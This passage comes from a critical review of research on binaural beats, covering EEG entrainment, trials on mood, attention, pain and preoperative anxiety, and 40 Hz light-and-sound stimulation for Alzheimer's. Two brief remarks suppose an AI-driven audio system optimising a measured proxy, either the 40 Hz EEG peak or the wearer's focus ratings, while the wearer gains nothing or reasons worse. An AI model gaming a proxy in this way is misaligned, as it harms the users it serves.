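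The only consistent pattern Ingendoh and colleagues saw in the designs was that no study that embedded the beats in pink noise found clear entrainment. Their tables also list what each study used for comparison, and sorting the results by comparison suggests a second pattern.

| Comparison condition | Studies | In line with entrainment | Against | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence only | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
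| Another sound (noise, a steady tone or a monaural beat) | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Comparing a beat with silence cannot separate the effect of the beat from the effect of hearing any sound. If the silence always comes first, the comparison also cannot rule out growing drowsiness, which raises theta activity by itself. Fourteen small studies are too few to prove that weak controls explain the split in results, but the better-controlled studies give clearly less support for entrainment.

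Both positive studies in the second row, the experiment by Orozco Perez and colleagues and one by Ioannou and colleagues, reported an ASSR. Ioannou and colleagues swept the beat from 1 to 48 Hz over a minute and found more alpha power while the beat was in the alpha range. They also found more alpha power when it was in the delta range, which simple entrainment would not predict.

### How large the response to a binaural beat is

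Orozco Perez and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of monaural and binaural beats, because their listeners heard both at the same rates and volume. At 40 Hz, the monaural beat produced 6.3 decibels more power than the binaural beat (about four times the power, or twice the amplitude). The binaural beat still produced a response, with power at 40 Hz 1.2 decibels, or about a third, higher than when the same people heard a 7 Hz binaural beat. Averaging had already removed most of the background before this increase was measured, so it would be much harder to see in the raw EEG. Listeners tended to say that the binaural beat pulsed more weakly, which fits its smaller response, since the ASSR grows with the loudness of the sound.

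One sentence in the results section of the paper by Orozco Perez and colleagues mistakenly gives the binaural beat the highest power at 40 Hz. The paper's statistical tests, discussion and abstract all contradict this. The review by Ingendoh and colleagues repeats the mistake in its results table and text. The journal, eNeuro, lists no correction on the paper's page. The error doesn't change the review's count, because the study found a response either way, but someone who read only the review would believe that the binaural illusion produces a stronger cortical response than a real pulse.

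Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, also picks up the response. Ross and Lopez (2020), in *40-Hz Binaural beats enhance training to mitigate the attentional blink*, found strong gamma activity during 40 Hz binaural beats and a smaller gamma response during 16 Hz beats. Earlier EEG and MEG studies by Schwarz and Taylor and by Draganova and colleagues used short bursts of sound and also found a 40 Hz response. Together, these studies are good evidence that the cortex responds to 40 Hz binaural beats.

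### Recordings that found no rise, or an ambiguous one

López-Caballero and Escera tested for an effect closer to what advertisers promise, a general rise in the brain rhythm that matches the beat. Fourteen students watched a silent film while beats at five rates, from 4.5 to 57 Hz, played for three minutes each, in binaural and monaural versions. Pink noise played before and after. EEG power did not change significantly at any rate, and neither did heart rate or skin conductance (a measure of sweating that rises with arousal). Skin conductance fell during the theta beats and rose during the alpha beats, the two slowest rates, but these shifts were not significant after correction for the number of tests and were not specific to binaural beats.

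The monaural beats had no effect on EEG power either, although they reliably produce an ASSR in other laboratories. This suggests that the method could not detect a narrow response. López-Caballero and Escera analysed 60 seconds at a time, which divides the spectrum into steps of one-sixtieth of a hertz, and then pooled the power over a 3.5 Hz window containing 210 steps. A steady response occupies roughly one of those steps. Even if the beat multiplied the power in that step by twenty, the total power in the window would rise by only about 9%. Orozco Perez and colleagues also criticise the study for not comparing each recording with its own baseline, which is the standard method. López-Caballero and Escera warn that fourteen people may be too few. Their result is reasonable evidence against a large, broad change in brain rhythms but weak evidence against a small ASSR.

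Engelbregt and colleagues tested 25 students with 40 Hz beats and got usable EEG from 19. Each student did an attention test while hearing pink noise, a monaural beat and a binaural beat for five minutes each. Power at 40 Hz rose at one of eleven electrodes, and only with the monaural beat. With the binaural beat, it was slightly lower than with noise. The monaural result is shaky because the researchers ran 22 statistical tests, eleven at 40 Hz and eleven at 45 Hz, and accepted a fairly high rate of false positives. However, the increase appeared near the front of the midline, where a 40 Hz response is usually strong. The researchers concluded that their recordings did not confirm entrainment by binaural beats.

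A newer study reaches a more positive conclusion on thin evidence. In *Analysis of the effect of 6‐Hz binaural beats*, Scala, Marotta and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 20 healthy adults during about ten minutes each of silence, a 6 Hz binaural beat, a 6 Hz monaural beat and noise from an Italian street market. Only the binaural beat raised 6 Hz activity compared with silence, in the left cuneus and precuneus, towards the back of the brain. The researchers describe this as entrainment.

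Everyone heard the sounds in the same order, with the binaural beat first after the silence, so the change may reflect the switch from silence to sound, as Scala and colleagues acknowledge. The result only just reached significance, with test values between 3.48 and 3.56 against a threshold of 3.46. The monaural beat fell short of that threshold, but the researchers did not directly test whether the two beats differed. Their other connectivity finding, stronger links between the left and right auditory areas, appeared with all three sounds, including the market sound.

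Fixed rates such as 6 or 40 Hz may be a poor test of entrainment if it depends on how close the beat is to the listener's own rhythm. In *Long Term Use of Personalised Binaural Beats in the Alpha Range*, Battù, Lupo and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the alpha frequency of each of 11 students and set the beat to match it. The students listened daily for ten days. A classifier could tell EEG recorded during the beat from EEG recorded before it with 82 to 86% accuracy, but it did better, at about 90%, with EEG recorded after the sound had stopped. This could reflect a lasting effect or just changes in brain activity over twenty minutes of sitting with eyes covered, and the study had no sham group to separate the two. Alpha power at the front of the head fell, whereas the entrainment hypothesis predicts a rise.

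### Brain responses and what listeners felt

Several of these experiments also measured how people felt or performed, and the brain response predicted neither well. In Orozco Perez and colleagues' experiment, ratings did not differ significantly between the beats and silence (p = 0.16 for relaxation, 0.29 for absorption), even though one beat had produced about four times as much 40 Hz power as another. Two people reported falling asleep, which may have made the ratings less reliable. Regardless of the sound, people had less theta at the front of the scalp during the blocks they found most relaxing than during those they found least relaxing. That comparison was exploratory, but it conflicts with the idea that increasing theta makes people calmer.

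In the experiment by Engelbregt and colleagues, students reported the direction of the middle arrow in a row, or the opposite direction, depending on the colour. They made the most errors with the monaural beat, the only one that had raised 40 Hz power, and the fewest with the binaural beat. Reaction times did not differ. The researchers conclude that binaural beats improve attention, but the advantage over pink noise rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.038). The usual two-sided test would give about 0.076, which is not significant. If the benefit is real, it did not come from the rise in gamma power that the theory requires.

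Nine of the eleven students whom Battù and colleagues tested said they felt more relaxed, but the brain rhythm that is supposed to accompany relaxation weakened at the front of the head. Lying back with a daily audio track and expecting it to help could easily explain why they felt more relaxed.

Recordings make it certain that the brain responds to rhythmic sound at the sound's own rate, even for binaural beats at 40 Hz, where the response is small. They have not shown that binaural beats entrain the brain's rhythms widely, and they cannot settle whether the sound affects mood or performance, which needs trials that measure those directly. This matters for a device that adjusts its sound using the wearer's EEG. Because the auditory steady-state response (ASSR) grows with loudness, a system that learned to maximise the 40 Hz peak would tend to play louder and more sharply pulsed sound, and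 the larger peak would look like success even if the wearer felt no better.

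## Trials of binaural beats for mood, anxiety, attention and memory

The best-known meta-analysis of the trials, *Efficacy of binaural auditory beats in cognition, anxiety, and pain perception* (Garcia-Argibay, Santed and Reales, 2018), is favourable. It averaged the results of 22 studies of memory, attention, anxiety and pain, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average effect was g = 0.45 in favour of binaural beats. If that figure is right, the average listener does better than about 67% of people who did not hear the beats, which is a worthwhile benefit from an audio file that costs almost nothing.

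The reported benefit of binaural beats is doubtful because most trials are small, many of the hospital trials compare the beats with silence, and the largest trial found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

### The pooled estimates

The figure of 0.45 averages 35 effects from 22 studies, so some studies contributed several results from the same people. According to *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue*, the effects were larger for anxiety and pain than for memory and attention. Garcia-Argibay and colleagues also found larger effects with longer listening, and with listening before a task rather than only during it. A real effect might well grow with the dose, but longer sessions also give people more time to rest, and nobody assigned the trials at random to long or short sessions.

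Basu and Banerjee (2022), in *Potential of binaural beats intervention for improving memory and attention*, covered only those two abilities and found a similar average, g = 0.40, from 31 effects in 15 studies. The two analyses cover some of the same ground and probably share trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Basu and Banerjee also found conflicting results, especially on whether theta and beta beats help with recall, recognition and attention. The average could mean that beats help a little with everything, but it could just as easily come from a mix of trials in which they help a lot, do nothing or do harm.

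Neither average accounts for the quality of the trials. *Does brain entrainment using binaural auditory beats affect pain perception*, a 2024 review, notes that earlier reviews, including the one by Garcia-Argibay and colleagues, did not assess risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a trial skewed its result. The 2024 review rated 13 of its 16 randomised pain trials as high risk and the other three as raising some concerns. A common problem was that patients rated their own pain and may have known which treatment they were getting.

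The reviewers also declined to pool the pain trials because they differed too much. The medical procedures ranged from removing a ureteral stent, which takes about three minutes, to spinal surgery lasting 170 minutes. Some patients listened beforehand and others throughout, and six of the 13 trials on acute pain did not report the rate of the beat. The reviewers regard beats in the alpha range, or a mixture from delta to alpha, as a possible treatment for acute pain, but rate the evidence as low or very low in quality. They found only three trials on chronic pain. Two reported less pain with beats than with a steady tone, but only one of those two gave enough data to recalculate the effect, and the reviewers' recalculation showed no effect.

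Elnazer (2026), in *Music and binaural beat interventions for young adults*, also judged pooling inappropriate for ten trials of music, beats and combined light and sound. Most of the effect sizes that could be calculated were between 0.3 and 0.6. Elnazer reports a larger average effect against silence or usual care (0.47) than against active comparisons such as relaxation or pink noise (0.35). We would expect this difference if some of the benefit comes from receiving any pleasant treatment.

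However, the figures behind this comparison are unreliable. Elnazer cites two trials with silence or usual care as the control, but one had no usable effect size, so 0.47 appears to be the result of a single trial. The two binaural-beat trials with active comparisons had effects of 0.59 and 0.34, which also average about 0.47. Passive controls probably inflate effects in this field, but Elnazer's numbers don't establish this.

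*The effects of music and auditory stimulation on autonomic arousal* reviewed 31 studies that recorded heart, skin or pupil responses to music, noise or beats. It found that the evidence linking those responses to mental performance was mixed or insufficient.

### What small trials can and cannot detect

A trial needs about 78 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.45, by the usual formula n ≈ 15.7/d², and smaller trials are more likely to miss it.

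| People per group | Chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17% |
| 20 | about 30% |
| 40 | about 52% |
| 78 | 80% |
| 100 | about 89% |

The chronic pain trials had 10 to 32 people per group, and the acute pain trials had 15 to 84. Even a simple comparison in which each person hears both sounds needs about 39 people to detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Engelbregt and colleagues tested 25 people in the attention study that Basu and Banerjee cite.

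If the true effect size were 0.45 and a typical trial had 20 people per group, only about three trials in ten would reach significance, so a literature made up mostly of successes would be missing many failures. In Elnazer's review, five trials reported significant results without giving enough data to calculate an effect size, and all five were positive. Even if each trial had an even chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only about 1 in 32.

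By a rough calculation, publication bias could more than double the average effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and every trial has 20 people per group. If journals published every significant result in favour of beats but only one in ten of the other results, the published average would be about 0.46. If they published one in five of the others, it would be about 0.35. If beats had no effect, publishing one in ten of the others would produce an average of only about 0.14.

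Severe publication bias could therefore turn a small effect into one of 0.45, but it would be unlikely to produce 0.45 if beats had no effect. Either beats have some effect or the individual trials contain other errors that favour them, such as weak comparisons and researchers' freedom to choose among many outcomes.

### Expectation, and the largest trial

A listener who believes that a sound improves thinking may try harder or rate the session more favorably. Klichowski, Wicher and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse effect of home-use binaural beats brain stimulation*, suspected that this belief accounts for any benefit people get from listening at home. They recruited 1,000 adults in Poland, who took a two-part test of abstract reasoning on their own computers or phones. Everyone took the first part in silence, and most people heard a sound during the second. The researchers excluded 80 people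 whose first scores suggested guessing or confusion, leaving 920.

In one experiment, 369 people chose between a "basic study" with neutral sounds and a "study with brain stimulation", which promised sounds that improve brain activity. Everyone then heard the same 15 Hz binaural beat. Scores fell by nearly six percentage points overall, with no significant difference between the two groups, which suggests that belief alone was not enough to produce a benefit.

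This is weaker evidence about expectation than it looks, because people picked their own label and those who chose stimulation had already scored five to eight points higher on the first part. Klichowski and colleagues also accept that their procedure did not strongly induce a placebo effect. A better test would assign the labels at random and ask people how much they expected to gain.

Their other experiment is more informative. A program randomly assigned people to silence, classical music, a steady tone, a 5 Hz beat or a 15 Hz beat, and told them only that they would hear "some sounds". The analysis covered 551 people, with 95 to 135 in each group, more than the 78 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.45. Scores did not change significantly with silence, music or the steady tone. With either beat, scores fell by five to seven points, about one puzzle out of 18. Compared with the steady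 tone, the effect was d = −0.45 for the 5 Hz beat and −0.44 for the 15 Hz beat, almost exactly the size of the average effect that Garcia-Argibay and colleagues reported, but in the opposite direction.

The two beats impaired performance equally, although in theory a 5 Hz beat should make people drowsy and a 15 Hz beat should sharpen them. Klichowski and colleagues suggest that both interfered with the brain's beta rhythm and produced slow theta waves, but they recorded no EEG. A simpler explanation is that a throbbing sound distracts people from solving puzzles. The researchers point out that a steady tone sounds very similar and did no harm, but it doesn't throb. Testing a monaural beat at the same rate would have shown whether the harm came from the pulsing or from something specific to binaural beats.

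The trial's other weaknesses are that nobody supervised the listeners and that the silence group started 13 points ahead of the 5 Hz group on one of the two reasoning tests. Still, it used random assignment and had far more participants than most trials in the field, and the result held on both tests. The result also fits the finding by Garcia-Argibay and colleagues that beats work better when played before a task than when played only during it. The trial is the most relevant evidence available for people who play "focus" beats while they work, and it suggests that the beats may interfere with their work.

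### Trials that compared beats with other sounds

A steady tone is a good sham for a binaural beat because it has nearly the same pitch and can have the same loudness. In *Effect of Binaural Beats on Affective Symptoms and Performance*, researchers mixed both with pink noise and described both to participants only as "auditory tones". Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was hearing which sound. Of the 63 people, 14 heard a 6 Hz beat, 14 a 10 Hz beat, 14 a 16 Hz beat and 21 the steady tone. The beats had no significant effect on how many digits people could remember, or on blood pressure, heart rate or skin conductance. Blood pressure fell in every group, probably because people settled down during the session.

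Ratings of stress fell more with the 10 Hz beat than with the steady tone (p = 0.022), which the researchers present as their main finding. But they tested three beats on at least eight outcomes, which makes at least 24 comparisons. Even if the beats did nothing, 24 comparisons at a 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 70%. The researchers acknowledge that none of their findings would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The trial is also weak evidence that the beats have no other effects, because with groups of 14 and 21 people it had 80% power only for effects of nearly one standard deviation or more.

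Splitting participants into more conditions makes the problem worse. In *A parametric investigation of binaural beats for brain entrainment* (2025), researchers in Texas and Buffalo tested 80 students on a sustained-attention task. They varied the beat frequency (beta or gamma), the tone frequency (near 340 or 400 Hz), when the beat started (before the task or with it) and background noise (present or absent), which made 16 conditions with about five students in each. Every student also did the task with a control sound on another visit.

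Comparing the 40 students who heard beta beats with the 40 who heard gamma is reasonable, but it has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The reported benefit was narrower, an improvement in general performance when gamma beats were combined with the lower tone and background noise, which only about ten students heard. The trial varied four factors with two options each, which allows 15 effects and interactions for each outcome. Testing all of them would give a 54% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing worked. The beats also did not slow the decline in attention during the task, the benefit that someone buying a concentration aid would most want.

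Other trials of 40 Hz beats have had discouraging results. Borges, Arantes and Naves (2023), in *Influence of Binaural Beats Stimulation of Gamma Frequency over Memory Performance*, tested 30 people and found no significant change in memory or EEG compared with a control sound. Leistiko, Madanat and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of gamma frequency binaural beats on attention and anxiety*, did not reproduce the improvement in attention that earlier work had suggested.

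Any effect of binaural beats may come from the sound's apparent movement rather than from the beating. A binaural beat works through a changing time difference between the ears, the same cue that a moving object produces. In *A new perspective on binaural beats*, Sudre, Kronland-Martinet and colleagues (2024) therefore compared it with a tone that pans from side to side and a string of beeps that alternates between left and right. Their control was a monaural beat, which does not move. Of the 38 participants, half heard all four sounds at 6 Hz and half heard them at 40 Hz. Using the figure of 0.45 from Garcia-Argibay and colleagues, the researchers calculated that they needed only 16 people per group.

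The moving sounds all appeared to help people relax. In the 40 Hz group, scores for mental relaxation rose from 27.3 before the experiment to about 33.8 after the binaural beat, 33.7 after panning and 33.2 after the beeps. The monaural beat did not raise scores significantly. None of the sounds affected attention. Sudre and colleagues concluded that the sounds' movement, not their beating, relaxes people.

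Their data support a weaker conclusion. They measured the starting score only once, before the first session, so the gains mix the effect of the sounds with people getting used to the laboratory. The significant gains in relaxation were all measured against that score, and a significant gain with one sound but not another does not show that the two sounds differ. If the result holds up, it undermines the usual marketing claim, because the 40 Hz beat is supposed to make people alert but relaxed them about as much as the 6 Hz beat did.

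### Beats against silence, noise or nothing

*Effects of self-administered binaural beats on meditative and introspective states* (Amd, 2026) reports the largest recent effects on mood. Students at the University of the South Pacific used a web page to play themselves five minutes of sound and rated five moods before and after. Amd chose five minutes because several people in an unpublished pilot had felt dizzy or had other unpleasant sensations after six to eight minutes. With a 6 Hz beat, calmness and focus rose by 0.74 to 1.01 standard deviations, about twice the pooled average.

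Those figures compare each group after listening with the same group before. In the first experiment, all 101 students heard a beat, at 3, 6, 9 or 12 Hz. The overall tests of whether the rate mattered fell just short of significance (p = 0.09 and 0.10), and one became significant only after Amd removed outlying scores. The second experiment had better controls, with 118 students divided among a 6 Hz beat, the same beat in pink noise, pink noise alone and silence.

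In that experiment, the comparison between groups also favours the beats. The published averages and spreads imply that students who heard the beat alone gained about 0.6 standard deviations more in calmness, and about 1.0 more in focus, than those who heard only noise. People calming down over five minutes doesn't fully explain the result, since the noise and silence groups had the same amount of time.

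A bigger problem is that more than 99% of the students correctly named the condition they were in. Amd advertised the study as about "auditory stimulation and well-being", included no steady tone and did not register an analysis plan in advance. Someone who sits through five minutes of silence in a study of sound and well-being has little reason to report feeling better. Amd argues that expectation should have improved every mood, whereas happiness and contentment barely changed. But people who expect a relaxing sound probably expect to feel calmer, not happier. The results are compatible with either a real effect or a placebo effect, and a convincing sham would be needed to tell them apart.

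Amd also ran equivalence tests and found that most of the other mood changes were practically negligible. Amd set the limit for "negligible" at about 0.6 standard deviations because the sample could not reliably detect anything smaller. Most researchers would call an effect of 0.5 medium, so these tests do not rule out effects of that size.

Students in Amd's trial reported feeling more focused with a binaural beat, while people in the experiments by Klichowski and colleagues reasoned worse with one. Neither study measured both ratings and reasoning, so nobody knows whether the two effects occur in the same person. If they do, an AI system that chose sounds based on the wearer's focus ratings could keep playing a beat that worsened their reasoning.

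Some trials have no comparison group. In *40 Hz binaural beats entrainment enhances the mood and cognition* (2024), 40 medical students listened to beats for 15 minutes, three times a week, for three weeks. Afterwards, their moods had improved, and so had their scores on the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what it says. But a lighter timetable could have improved their moods, and practice could have improved their test scores. The researchers also reported that women gained more in happiness and calmness and men more in cognitive performance, but differences between subgroups of about twenty people are especially likely to be due to chance.

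### Beats that nobody can hear

One research group in South Korea claims that binaural beats work even when they are inaudible. Of the published trials, theirs comes closest to testing whether a device could alter a person's thinking without playing anything the person could notice. In *Effect of Inaudible Binaural Beats Stimulation Timing and Task Performance Level*, 30 people in their twenties received tones of 18,000 Hz in one ear and 18,010 Hz in the other. They watched a square light up in one of four positions and pressed a key whenever the position matched the one three steps earlier.

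Each person did the task four times: without beats, with beats before it, with beats during it, and with beats both before and during it. Accuracy, measured as correct responses minus false alarms, averaged 0.55 without beats. It was 0.10 higher with beats only before the task and 0.15 higher with beats only during it. Reactions were 46 to 72 milliseconds faster in the three conditions with beats. Playing the beats both before and during the task gave the smallest gain, which the researchers attribute to the brain getting used to them.

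Practice is a much more likely explanation, because the session without beats always came first and people improve at this kind of task as they repeat it. The researchers shuffled the order of only the three beat conditions. Shuffling all four conditions would have tested the practice explanation without adding any sessions.

They also report that the beats mainly helped the weaker performers, but chance and practice could produce the same pattern. They identified the weaker performers from their scores in the control session, which came first. Some of those 15 people were having a bad session and would have scored closer to their usual level the next time anyway, a tendency called regression to the mean. Some of the 15 stronger performers had been lucky and would have dropped back. If practice then raised everyone's scores a little, the weaker group would improve a lot and the stronger group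 would hardly change. The results match this pattern, with the weaker group gaining between 0.15 and 0.27 and the stronger group hardly changing.

Tones of 18,000 Hz are also far above the limit of about 1,000 Hz for binaural beats, so the brain has no timing difference from which to construct a beat. The same team says that an earlier study found more alpha activity with inaudible beats, but the researchers did not measure brain activity this time. An independent laboratory would need to reproduce the effect, with the control in random order, before anyone should treat inaudible beats as a realistic means of manipulation.

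### Anxiety before and during medical procedures

The best evidence for a real effect comes from hospitals. Patients waiting for surgery are often frightened, so they have more anxiety to reduce than healthy students do. Researchers can also measure blood pressure and drug doses instead of relying only on questionnaires. In *The effect of binaural beat audio on anxiety*, patients who listened to binaural-beat music during a bronchoscopy, an examination of the airways with a flexible tube, had lower anxiety scores and lower blood pressure than a control group. The same paper describes similar benefits before general anaesthesia and during cataract surgery. Medznat's *Binaural beats as a behavioral intervention in dentistry*, a summary of a review of nine dental studies, reports that beats lower anxiety and partially affect pain.

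Some of the outcomes are hard to explain as patients giving polite answers on a questionnaire. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative binaural beats reduce remimazolam dosage and enhance safety in anesthesia induction*, report that patients who heard beats before surgery needed less of the sedative remimazolam. Several trials in the pain review also measured how much painkiller or sedative patients received during surgery.

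Patients who listen to one of these recordings through headphones therefore probably feel calmer, but it is much less clear that the beat is the cause. *The Effect of Binaural Beat Audio on Operative Pain and Anxiety* (Loong, Ling and colleagues, 2022) compared beats with silent earphones in 61 cataract patients. Patients with silent earphones know they are untreated and hear no pleasant sound that might distract them from the operation. A trial with this comparison tests the combined effect of sound, attention and expectation.

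Ordinary music does about as well without binaural beats. *Personalized Perioperative Music Listening*, a 2026 review, cites an overview of 188 controlled trials with 16,884 patients, which found music to be the most consistently effective non-drug treatment for anxiety before surgery. A 2026 meta-analysis described in EMJ's *Music Matches Benzodiazepines in Reducing Perioperative Anxiety* found music about as effective as benzodiazepines, the usual calming drugs. One patient benefited for every four who listened, and the benefit was equivalent to 5.7 points on the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire. *Effect of music on preoperative anxiety and postoperative pain* gives a similar figure, 6.8 points, from three studies of gynaecological surgery.

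Venkatesan and colleagues recorded a similar drop, about six points on the same questionnaire, when people listened to a relaxing song with a monaural beat mixed in. They matched the beat to the song's tempo, about one pulse a second. Listeners who heard the beat without the song had about the same anxiety scores before and after (33.8 and 34.0) and felt slightly less energetic. The song seems the most likely cause of the drop, although the beat might conceivably work only in combination with music.

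The best way to test whether binaural beats add to the effect of music is to compare the same music with and without them. Venkatesan and colleagues describe two trials that come close to this. In a trial of cataract patients, those who heard music with beats had less anxiety, lower blood pressure and a slower heart rate than those who wore silent earphones, but the advantage over music alone was in heart rate. In an online trial by Mallik and Russo, music with beats reduced anxiety more than music alone among people with moderate habitual anxiety. Yan, Liu and Hu (2025), who reviewed music in eye surgery, also suggest that music with binaural beats may work better than other music, but the trials they compared differed in more than the beats.

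If a beat adds anything to the effect of music, the extra effect is probably small, and the existing trials could easily have missed it or found it by chance. Reliably detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 393 patients per group, and Loong and colleagues had 61 in total. A hospital that already plays music to its patients could run a large enough trial cheaply by adding a quiet beat to the recordings for a randomly chosen half of them. Few patients would notice the beat, which would also solve the problem of blinding.

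## 40 Hz light and sound for Alzheimer's disease

The best-funded test of rhythmic stimulation is for Alzheimer's disease rather than mood or concentration. Cognito Therapeutics, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a headset called Spectris that flashes light and pulses sound 40 times a second. The company had raised $128 million by 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Putting a bright idea to the test*. In November 2026 it presented results from a year-long trial in more than 600 patients. The device did not do significantly better than a sham on the main outcome, though the company reports a benefit in patients with mild disease.

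### Flickering light, then sound, in mice

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid beta builds up between neurons and clumps into plaques. Patients also have disturbed gamma rhythms. Around 2014 Hunter Iaccarino, a doctoral student in Li-Huei Tsai's laboratory at MIT, tested whether producing a gamma rhythm would affect the amyloid. He used optogenetics, which switches genetically altered neurons on and off with light. Driving neurons at 40 Hz in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, lowered amyloid in mice, while other rates did not.

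Iaccarino, Tsai and colleagues reported in Nature in 2016 that an hour of light flickering at 40 Hz roughly halved amyloid beta in the visual cortex of young mice that had no plaques yet. The level rose again within a day. In older mice that already had plaques, an hour of flicker a day for a week reduced the plaques. The later human trials also used an hour a day.

These mice belong to a strain called 5XFAD, which carries five human mutations that cause rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's. They develop plaques within months of birth, whereas most patients have none of the mutations and accumulate plaques over decades. Bryce Mander, a psychiatry researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told The Transmitter, "We've cured mouse-heimer's thousands of times." Many treatments have cleared amyloid in such animals and then failed in people.

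Flickering light mostly affected the visual cortex, but Alzheimer's does its early damage elsewhere. In 2019 Tsai's group therefore tested a tone pulsed at 40 Hz, a rate to which the auditory cortex responds strongly. Neurons in the auditory cortex and the hippocampus fired in step with it. After an hour a day for a week, 5XFAD mice had less amyloid in both regions and did better on tests of spatial memory and of recognising familiar objects. Light and sound together also lowered amyloid in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which neither did alone. Cognito's headset combines the two for this reason.

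### What might clear the amyloid

Tsai's group first credited the drop in amyloid to microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, which can swallow debris. The cells changed shape after 40 Hz stimulation, and they clustered in several regions after combined light and sound. But stimulation still reduced amyloid when the researchers depleted the mice's microglia, and Tsai told The Transmitter that she now thinks microglia "probably are not very important".

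Her newer explanation involves the glymphatic system, in which cerebrospinal fluid (the clear liquid around the brain) flows through channels along blood vessels and carries away waste. Her group reported in Nature in February 2024 that 40 Hz light and sound increased the flow of fluid into the brains of 5XFAD mice and helped clear amyloid. Two specialists in the glymphatic system, Lauren Hablitz and Maiken Nedergaard, welcomed the result as direct evidence that activating neurons can speed up waste clearance.

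Commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers, questioned the statistics. One doubted that an experiment with five animals could produce such a small p-value, and suspected pseudoreplication, the error of treating several measurements from one animal as if they came from different animals. Suppose a researcher takes 20 measurements from each of five mice. If measurements from the same mouse are nearly identical, the study has only about five independent measurements, and a test that treats all 100 as independent will make the standard error about 4.5 times too small. Stanley Lazic, who writes about this problem, looked at the data and judged pseudoreplication "likely". Tsai replied that reviewers had checked the methods and the analysis.

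### The failed replication

György Buzsáki of New York University, Marisol Soula and other colleagues tested the original claim in a 2023 paper in Nature Neuroscience. They exposed two strains of Alzheimer's mice, 5XFAD and APP/PS1, to 40 Hz flicker while recording from electrodes in the visual cortex, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The flicker did not engage the gamma rhythms that these regions produce on their own, and neurons in the hippocampus responded only weakly. The mice tended to avoid the light. Neither their amyloid nor the shape of their microglia changed reliably.

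The failure to find less amyloid is stronger evidence against the treatment than the failure to find entrainment, because the treatment might work through evoked responses alone.

Tsai and colleagues responded that Buzsáki's team had pooled mice of different ages, sexes and strains. The criticism is fair, because mixing animals adds variation that can hide a real effect. But patients vary much more than laboratory mice, so an effect that shows up only in closely matched animals would be a poor basis for a treatment.

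Scientists at OptoCeutics argued that the replication might have succeeded with more mice. The company has an interest in the answer, since it was testing its own 40 Hz light box and selling it for about $2,000 as a "general wellness" product. If more mice are needed to see the effect, it is smaller than the 2016 paper suggested, because a treatment that halves amyloid should have a visible effect in a small group of animals.

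Tsai also cites other laboratories that found less amyloid after 40 Hz flicker, and mouse studies that reported benefits for insomnia, stroke and brain injury. The mouse evidence made it reasonable to try the treatment in people but gave only weak grounds for expecting it to work.

### The MIT pilot and OVERTURE

Tsai's colleagues at MIT ran a pilot trial in 15 people with mild Alzheimer's, published in 2022. Eight used 40 Hz light and sound at home for an hour a day, and seven got constant light and white noise. After three months, the hippocampus had shrunk less in the treated group, and they were better at remembering which name went with which face. But with groups this small, a difference has to reach about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, and the researchers compared the groups on many measures.

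Five participants then continued for about two years without a control group. The researchers reported in 2025 that the three women with late-onset disease declined more slowly than similar patients in national databases, while the two men with early-onset disease did not benefit. In the two women who gave blood samples, levels of a form of the protein tau that is a marker of Alzheimer's fell by 47% and 19%. People who keep up a daily treatment for two years differ from the average patient in a database, so the comparison cannot show that the stimulation slowed their decline.

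Cognito's first multicentre trial, OVERTURE, was larger and had a sham control. It enrolled 76 people aged 50 or over with mild or moderate Alzheimer's, and assigned twice as many to the real device as to the sham. Participants used their device at home for an hour a day over six months, with help from a care partner, but only 53 finished. The primary measure of benefit was MADCOMS, a score that combines items from standard tests of thinking and daily function.

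Cognito Therapeutics later summarised the trial as "positive results" and listed three percentages. These percentages give a different impression when read alongside the other outcomes, which Hajós and colleagues published in 2024 and The Transmitter partly reports.

| Outcome after six months | Device compared with sham | On the company's list |
|---|---|---|
| MADCOMS, the primary measure of benefit | No significant difference | No |
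| CDR-SB, a clinician's rating of dementia severity | No significant difference | No |
| ADAS-Cog14, a long test of memory and language | No significant difference | No |
| Amyloid on brain scans | No change | No |
| ADCS-ADL, a carer's report of everyday abilities | 77% less decline | Yes |
| MMSE, a short test of thinking scored out of 30 | 76% less decline | Yes |
| Whole-brain volume | 69% less shrinkage | Yes |

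Researchers tried 40 Hz stimulation because they hoped it would lower amyloid, but amyloid did not change. If the device helps patients, it must do so in some other way.

The percentages are also likely to be exaggerated. If the people who finished were still split two to one, there were about 35 in the device group and 18 in the sham group, and a difference had to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. A modest real effect could have reached that size only if chance had made it look much larger. Hajós and colleagues said that the trial was too small to test efficacy, and called the favourable results nominally significant, meaning that they had not corrected for the number of outcomes.

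The publicity was less cautious. Fierce Biotech's *Cognito's light-and-sound therapy slows Alzheimer's declines in clinical study* reported that the treatment had helped memory and cognition. When the trial appeared in a journal, Cognito Therapeutics advertised 78% and 81% slower decline on two parts of ADCS-ADL. It later announced that a post hoc analysis, one planned after the results were known, showed that the device "significantly slows the progression" of the disease. Medical Device Network reported the main result of that analysis as 4.83 months saved over six months of treatment. Taken literally, treated patients would have declined as much in six months as others do in about five weeks.

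Forty-four people continued into a 12-month extension in which everyone used the real device. Those who had started on the sham now declined at about the same rate as those who had used the device throughout, but did not catch up with them. Cognito Therapeutics presents this as a sign that the treatment alters the disease itself. The same pattern would appear if the device did nothing and the two groups had already come to differ by chance or because of dropouts. The extension had no sham group, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

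### HOPE

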